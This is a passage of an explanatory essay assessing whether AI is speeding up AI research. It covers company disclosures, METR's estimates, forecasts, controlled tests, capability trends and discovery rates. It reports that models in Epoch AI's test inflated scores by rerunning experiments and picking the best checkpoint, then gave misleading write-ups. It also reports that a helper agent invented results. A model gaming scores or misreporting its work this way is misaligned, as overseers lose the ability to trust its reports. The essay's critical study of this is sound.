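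In later documents, Anthropic put the speedup closer to a doubling. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

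METR's October assessment started instead from how fast Anthropic's models were improving, measured mainly by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the models' scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, then rose by about 29 points a year after October 2025. That is 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast based on this result. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

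They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish member of the group, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

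The 1.7 combines METR's measurement of the pace with its guess that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If the pace has risen to P times its old level, AI's contribution is

P ÷ (1 + 0.2 × (P − 1))

If P is 2, this gives 1.7. A P between 1.3 and 3 would not have surprised METR, and that range gives results from 1.2 to 2.1. METR found 1.4 when it included other companies' models. With that figure, AI's contribution is only 1.3, which would have surprised the forecasters much less.

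METR offered two explanations for that lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration could be measurement error.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which depend on METR's estimate to different degrees. For the most dramatic result, they ran their model many times and kept only the runs in which AI's speedup reached 1.7 by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also have a speedup of 1.2 in May, because fewer of the remaining runs have very rapid growth.

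A simpler method projects the recent pace of progress forward without further acceleration and reaches the same milestone by the end of 2027. This method depends on the pace having really increased, but not on AI having caused the increase. Extrapolating researchers' own reports of uplift gives mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how many of its tasks AI can do gives late 2027. If METR's estimate turned out to be wrong, the forecast would probably move later rather than have to be abandoned, but much of the remaining evidence would come from Anthropic or from people's impressions of their own productivity.

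The 1.7 is also higher than most of the spring estimates imply. Under Greenblatt's formula, it requires an uplift of about 3.7, but Kwa estimated 2.5 and Greenblatt 1.55. Either AI became much more useful to researchers between spring and October, or METR's estimate is too high, or the formula understates what faster researchers can do. More recent figures from Anthropic on code and time use would help determine which explanation is right.

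Other forecasters have also revised their views. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes new predictions by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as another reaction to the METR report. Because these revisions draw on the same report, their agreement adds little further evidence.

### What companies keep private and what the law requires

Outsiders cannot check the most important steps in METR's argument. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable commercial concern, but 凤凰网 notes that the redacted material includes the evidence for METR's conclusion that training compute does not explain the acceleration.

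METR has some independence from AI companies. It relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies for its work, although they give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR also secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted parts.

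OpenAI has published more about daily work but less about its effect. Its September report does not estimate how much faster research has become overall. It uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including some managers, and many of its charts show trends without the underlying data. In July, METR researchers said that AI companies had released a lot of useful data in the previous six months, but that many more facts would help.

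The companies could provide some of the missing information with little effort. Anthropic could publish the exact wording of its survey. It could also publish the share of time its researchers spend coding, which would let others test Kwa's calculation, and estimate how much of Claude's code is still in use after several months, as a rough guide to how much was worth writing. OpenAI could report how often people intervene in each kind of task.

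Companies may also have reasons to distort the numbers. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could understate automation for fear of government intervention, while one that wants to sell its agents has an incentive to overstate it. They suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data under common rules. Common definitions would matter too, since a company that counts scripts as code can report a higher share of AI-written code than one that does not, even if their researchers work the same way.

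The law requires companies to disclose little of this information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. A company can meet that requirement by explaining its procedures, without disclosing how much faster its research has become. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of compute for the systems it covers, but the compute used to train a model is weak evidence of how much of the research AI did.

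The confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend would also cover AI's role in high-stakes decisions and attempts by AI to subvert research. OpenAI has gone further, saying the law should require it and its rivals to publicly track their progress towards automated research. The choice of measure would matter, because a rule that required companies to report only the share of code written by AI would yield a number that is already close to its maximum and would miss the automation of research direction.

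## Controlled tests of AI doing AI research

Company records only show what AI has done since staff began to rely on it, and companies choose which successes to publish. METR (2026) notes that this selection biases reports of AI's contributions to research. A controlled test can avoid both problems because testers set the task in advance, count the failures, and can run the test as soon as they have access to a model. That is possibly months before a company changes its staffing, budgets or approval rules to use the new ability.

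However, a high score may not mean faster research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that benchmarks often compare models with earlier models rather than with people, favour tasks that are easy to grade, and sometimes reward training aimed at the test. They gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded it by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and work at that level may save little time if someone has to find and redo the parts that are wrong. In a later round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two newest models also fell short of the standard for an employee, although they lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

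### Tests with a score to improve

In most tests of AI research, the model tries to improve a number and a program checks the result. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a small AI model's training code as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

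This is a fair way to compare models because the task stays the same. The size of the speedup is much less informative. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code ran at less than 2% of the speed it could reach, whereas engineers have spent years tuning the code that trains the leading models. Anthropic itself warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speedup.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test of the same kind. The company ran 18 models a total of 153 times on a contest to train a small language model more efficiently by improving its optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model during training. Each run used eight high-end AI chips and lasted up to eight days. Running each model several times helps to separate ability from luck. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the resulting methods would work at larger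 scale or that anyone would use them in real training.

A model can do very well on such tasks and still fall short of automating research. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on the model's results in a low-budget version of a similar contest and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

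Anthropic's weak-supervision project, which it published in April 2026, gave agents more freedom. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much of a gap it closed:

share of gap recovered = (score reached − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

Two human researchers spent about a week trying to close the gap between a weak supervisor's score and the score of a strong model trained on correct answers. They recovered roughly 23% of the gap, while Claude agents recovered 97%. If the two scores were 60 and 80, the humans' result would be about 65 and the agents' would be above 79. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

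The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. The comparison may still be fair, because much of the benefit of automation is cheap extra hours, and the compute cost only about $18,000. The choice of problem is a bigger limitation. Anthropic used two small models so that each training run would take less than two hours, which let the agents try an idea, see its score and try another. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People also chose the question and decided how to score the answers, which can be the hardest part of a research project.

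Chen, Wen and Kirchner had more success with transfer in a follow-up project. Their agents devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The strongest methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. But these methods were not typical, and the agents again had benchmarks to aim at.

### Rediscovering a human invention

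In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), as a model teaching itself from its previous mistakes. The models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up.

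Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

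The models' own write-ups gave a better impression of their work. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, and picking the best of these can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method's score has a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented old or unhelpful techniques as new.

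This behaviour reduces the value of automation even when the research is good. If a person must check every result, agents that produce ten times as many results also create ten times as much checking. A high test score could therefore overstate the gain in research speed unless testers also record how long people need to verify the work.

Epoch AI then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without attributing the method to existing work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Neither model fully solved the task, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

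There are two reasons not to read too much into these failures. Researchers usually publish the methods that work, so the models had to match a human success rather than a typical human attempt. If a good team given the same budget would find something as good as SDPO one time in ten, two equally capable models would both fail 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Fable 5's result may understate what the company's own researchers can get from its models.

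### Questions with no score to improve

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions whose answers no program could grade. Each was the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

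Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional credit for computing. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made a prediction had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

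The original authors still clearly rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but gave them up after weak experiments on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued in its paper that the detector it had failed to build could not exist. The author who graded the paper called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

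The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers found many of the flaws that human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents, which would be a direct route to a feedback loop. But both papers under review were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

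More money would probably not have fixed the papers, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent used up the same $3,000 budget in just over two days but made many of the same mistakes. The team had also tried a small feedback loop by asking Fable 5 to improve the agents' instructions and tools after some trial runs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to fix the main problems.

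Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not inflate their results. They dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported a result. One possible reason for the difference is that only Epoch AI's task had a score to raise.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing, and they had days, while the authors had taken months. Several of the project's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, as the paper acknowledges. But grader bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the datasets were plainly weak and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

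A more serious doubt is whether AI progress depends much on this kind of open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, as researchers scale something up, fix what breaks and try again. If so, agents that cannot write a good conference paper could still speed up AI progress a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be what limits it.

### Choosing the next step

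Anthropic compared Claude's suggested next steps with its researchers' own choices, which comes closer to testing what the shadow evaluations found lacking. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion in 64% of cases where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but it preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of cases where the researcher had chosen well.

The two results can be combined. If p is the share of decisions at which researchers take a wrong turn, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion at a rate of

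0.64p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

This exceeds one half only if p is above about 68%. Anthropic's researchers presumably don't go wrong two times out of three, so following the model every time would make their decisions worse. The model's suggestions could still help a researcher who can tell when to take them. But Anthropic identified the wrong turns by looking at how the sessions ended, which a researcher can't do during a session.

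The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months is more informative than either figure alone, because every model was tested on the same set of wrong turns. The rise suggests that judgement is improving along with execution. But the judge is also a Claude model, so part of the rise could come from newer models giving answers that a Claude judge tends to score higher.

### Trials with human developers

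These tests mostly measure AI working alone, but a company's research speed also depends on how people work with it. METR's early 2025 trial directly measured how AI affected developers' speed, though its result is now mainly of historical interest. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

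A follow-up study suggested that newer models did speed developers up. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the method unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten four-hour tasks, and AI makes five of them four times as fast but does not help with the rest. The total time falls from 40 hours to 25, a speedup of 1.6. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no speedup.

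Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A task that used to take two hours might take three with an agent, but a developer who runs three agents on three such tasks finishes them all in three hours instead of six. The work gets done twice as fast even though each task takes 50% longer.

METR therefore changed its approach in February 2026, proposing shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, along with questionnaires and records of how developers use AI in practice (METR, 2026).

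METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot, published in November, that avoids both problems. Participants couldn't hold back tasks because they all had the same one, speeding up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. It also counted hours of active human work instead of the time each task took. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

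This measures researcher uplift, but it compares a newer model with an older one rather than with no AI. If the same gain applied to all of a researcher's work, Greenblatt's formula would imply research about 1.4 times as fast with unchanged compute (1.8^0.55). The real gain is probably smaller, because making code run faster is one of the things AI does best. If METR repeated the test with each new model, it could see whether each one saves researchers more time than the one before.

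### What success and failure imply about a loop

AI models now succeed so often on tasks with a clear score that success is weak evidence of a feedback loop. Leading models would probably do well whether or not they had sped up their developers' research. Failure would be more informative, because a company whose best model could not speed up a training script probably would not have automated much research.

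How much a failure on open-ended research should lower the probability of a feedback loop depends on the kind of loop. Suppose leading models have a 10% chance of failing a test like the shadow evaluations if AI can already do nearly all AI research, and a 95% chance if it cannot. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.1, so a failure lowers a 10% prior probability of near-full automation to about 1%. For a weaker loop, in which AI speeds up research while people still choose its direction, failure might be 90% likely with the loop and 95% likely without it. A failure would then lower a 20% prior probability only to about 19%.

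The numbers are invented, but recent evidence supports the distinction between accelerating research and being able to do a good research project alone. In October, METR estimated that AI had already sped up Anthropic's progress considerably. That same year, leading models failed Epoch AI's test and the shadow evaluations.

Success on open-ended questions would be much stronger evidence. With the same invented numbers, one success would raise the probability of near-full automation from 10% to 67%. The figure would be lower if the developer had tried many questions and published only its best result. Success would also not show that the loop could sustain itself, because compute could still limit how many of the agents' ideas a company can test.

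These tests are also becoming harder to repeat. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Once a paper is public, later models may learn its answer in training, as Astra apparently did. Testers need a new paper, which may be easier or harder than the last, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Using several unpublished papers in each round would reduce this problem, and giving human teams the same budget would show how often people also fail. Testers would also need access to the models companies use internally, without restrictions on AI research like those Anthropic placed on Fable 5.

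## Public trends in AI capability and discovery

Direct evidence of a feedback loop would be a change in the pace of progress across many models, which one model's test score can't show. Several organisations publish data series that could show such a change, some tracking what models can do and others tracking new discoveries. Anyone can study these series without a company's permission, but they reveal changes late, and a trend can speed up for reasons other than the automation of AI research.

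### Detecting a change in slope

Researchers usually plot AI progress on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth is a straight line and faster growth is a steeper one. Suppose a measure has doubled every seven months and then starts to double every three and a half. After t months, its lead over the old trend, counted in doublings, is

t ÷ 3.5 − t ÷ 7 = t ÷ 7

After seven months, the measure has doubled twice instead of once, so it is one doubling above the old trend. But individual models scatter around any trend. If the standard deviation of that scatter is half a doubling, a typical model takes the full seven months to reach two standard deviations above the old trend. About one model in 44 would score that high by chance even if the old trend still held. Smaller speedups take longer to notice. If the doubling time fell from seven months to five, the measure would take 17.5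 months to get one doubling ahead.

The research behind a model also happens months before anyone can test the result, which is why METR calls capability trends a lagging measure.

A single impressive model is weak evidence of a feedback loop. Claude Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index looked like six months of progress in two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers four explanations. The score might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. AI might be learning general skills that help with all long tasks. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they progressed three times as fast.

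Todd finds the first two most plausible. He doubts the last because, like Greenblatt, he thinks AI had made researchers only about 1.6 times as productive. He suggests checking whether the next one or two major models are also above trend.

People outside Anthropic converted its scores to Epoch AI's scale, compared them with those of other companies' models, and found that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend. A company that has fallen behind can improve quickly just by catching up, so its trend can steepen even when the industry's does not.

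### Time horizons

The best-known public measure of AI progress is probably the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI agent has a given chance of completing. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for five hours.

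The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found faster recent growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

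This was faster than some specialists had expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Another essay, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, attributed the fast growth to spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training took up a sizable part of compute.

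By November, neither the slowdown nor a further speedup had clearly appeared. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is no shorter than the 89 days METR had already measured for the period since 2024. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but time horizons show no clear sign of the extra acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

The slope also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. Errors in the human completion times matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of those times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

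The horizons of individual models are much less certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the time, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older ones less, which made the trend slightly flatter.

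The time-horizon scale can also distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range in 2024. In May, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour, a doubling every 2.7 months. Over the next nine months the horizon rose to 320 minutes, a doubling every 3.7 months. The easier range therefore explains some of the fast growth in 2024, but growth afterwards was still much faster than the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months.

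Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Some tests also have scores close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, so neither test can now show whether progress is speeding up.

Time horizons mostly cover tasks with checkable answers, and AI does worse at tasks that need judgement. In the November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

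Time horizons on real work inside companies also seem to be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates METR's trend to a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate from its internal work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may exist because some real tasks were impossible as set, an objection Naam discusses. Growth matters more than the level for detecting a loop. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but this is the work that a feedback loop would have to speed up.

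### An acceleration without a feedback loop

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI capability for a change in the pace of progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. It then dropped some of the data to see whether a different curve would predict best. It also tried filling in values between releases, because companies that release models more often can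 appear to progress faster.

Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact pace is uncertain.

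WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed an acceleration.

Reasoning models appeared in 2024, when Claude still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's new code. People therefore seem to have caused this acceleration by finding a better way to train models and then spending heavily on it.

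This precedent makes any later acceleration weaker evidence of a loop. The earlier example used a 5% probability of a doubled pace without a loop. But the pace has recently more than doubled on several measures without one, so 20% may be a fairer guess. The likelihood ratio then falls from 10 to 2.5, and a doubled pace raises the probability of a loop from 20% to only 38%, instead of 71%.

It is hard to tell from the abilities that improved whether a feedback loop caused the acceleration. The acceleration was in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, but a feedback loop might well speed up progress in the same areas. Timing is more useful evidence, since a loop should speed up progress only after models have become useful to researchers.

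### Compute efficiency

Capability scores rise when companies use more compute, even if their algorithms stay the same. Compute efficiency is meant to isolate improvements in algorithms by measuring how much less compute developers need to reach a given performance.

In practice, algorithmic progress is hard to separate from growth in compute. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that, in experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, new algorithms saved proportionally more compute in larger models. If an algorithm cuts the compute needed for a small model by half and for a large model by 90%, a company that moves from small models to large ones will see its efficiency gain grow from twofold to tenfold without any new discovery. Measured algorithmic progress would then speed up because the company had bought more chips.

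Even a perfect measure of efficiency would not show what caused an improvement. It could come from more chips, which allow more experiments, or more staff, who produce more ideas. If AI was involved, it may have invented the method or only written the code. Companies sometimes credit AI with particular gains. METR's August survey of discoveries quotes Google DeepMind as saying that its AlphaEvolve system cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main model, by 1%, and OpenAI as saying that work by GPT-5.6 Sol made text generation over 15% more efficient.

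If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress and a 15% gain about six and a half weeks. These improvements are useful, but companies choose which ones to announce, and a few examples are not enough to show whether the overall pace has changed.

### Discoveries in security, mathematics and optimisation

METR's survey *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) examines whether people and AI together are making discoveries faster. It takes January 2026 as the point from which AI's effect might be visible. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

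The clearest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could exploit.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

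AI receives credit for only a small part of the increase at Firefox and Microsoft. Some finders may not have mentioned their tools, or people may have searched harder because they feared attackers would use AI. The increase is also smaller among more severe flaws. The security company VulnCheck found that reported vulnerabilities rose 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while flaws known to have been exploited rose 10%. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw years after its disclosure, so the 10% figure may catch up.

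METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated too. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint site roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. However, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, June 2026) found that papers did not contain more theorems than before and that errors in proofs had not become rarer.

Lists of open problems are a better guide to important discoveries, but mathematicians solve few of the problems in any year. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from the lists that METR checked, including the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. One of the lists, by the mathematician Ben Green, had averaged just under two solutions a year from 2019 to 2025. METR considered this weak evidence of acceleration. It called the Millennium Prize Problems, another list, too sparse to show a trend because mathematicians had solved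 only one of the seven.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. The rate of solutions seems to have increased, with a burst of AI solutions in 2026, but METR could date the solutions only roughly. In April 2026 Bloom named the ten problems he considered most important. One was the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May, as The Decoder (2026) reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

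METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven optimisation series it examined, which included chess software, data compression and the training of small AI models. Stockfish, a leading chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 on fixed hardware. Its developers credit a language model with one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and similar problems, became 13% faster in 2022 and 0.6% faster in 2025.

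Algorithm improvements are the most relevant category for a feedback loop, because much AI research consists of making algorithms more efficient, whereas finding a flaw in a web browser does not improve the next model. METR found the result puzzling. In January 2026, researchers had reported beating the record on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost.

METR suggests several explanations for the differences between fields. People may have spent more on AI in security, where Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free use. AI may be better suited to some problems, perhaps because companies trained it on them. Some fields have better records, so an acceleration is easier to see. Companies may also keep their discoveries secret, which seems especially likely for AI algorithms.

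### The nanoGPT contest

The nanoGPT speedrun is the closest public proxy for AI research. Contestants race to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance on eight chips, and they publish their code. Some of their inventions have spread to large models. The best known is Muon, an optimiser that the developers of Kimi K2, a leading Chinese model, later adopted. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

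AI had a small part in this. By August, METR knew of five records credited to AI. It had examined four of them in April and found no deep ideas, though one agent noticed that the code had been ignoring a setting for months. Recent human records were not much deeper, and four cases are too few for a firm comparison. Public information also leaves out failed attempts and the cost of the agents' work.

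The pace did not increase sharply in 2026 either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports 82 records and a 33-fold total speedup by the summer, which implies training time fell by only about 5% after March. Progress had been slow from January to August 2025 and steadier from September. METR thinks contestants' unreported use of AI could have contributed to the later improvement.

To test whether too little had been spent on agents, METR estimated how much an agent can spend before a person with the same budget would achieve more. It calls this amount the expenditure horizon. Interviews with two prolific contestants suggested that a 1% speedup costs about $2,500 of human labour. METR then ran six models on the contest, spending more than $10,000. The best had expenditure horizons of up to about $3,000. Two older models seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when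 METR repeated the measurements. Agents appear to find some cheap improvements and then stall, although the estimate of human costs is very uncertain.

A larger effort made more progress on a version of the contest in which entrants mainly change the optimiser and try to reduce training steps instead of minutes. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks in May, and one cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. By August people had regained the lead with a record of 2,600, though some may have used AI. In Prime Intellect's later comparison, the best agent ran on Claude Fable 5 and reached 2,726.

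The contest's model is also a tiny fraction of the size of the leading companies' models. It has 124 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and a trick that helps at that size may be useless at a larger one. Slow progress in the contest is therefore only modest evidence that AI is not speeding up research at the companies.

### The matrix-multiplication reversal

One of the seven series in which METR saw no sign of acceleration in August changed completely within months. It tracks the exponent ω (omega) in n^ω, roughly the number of operations needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices, or square grids of numbers. Mathematicians have tried to lower ω since the 1960s. The record fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered it by a total of only 0.0024, to 2.3713 in 2024. People had made all of the improvements up to August.

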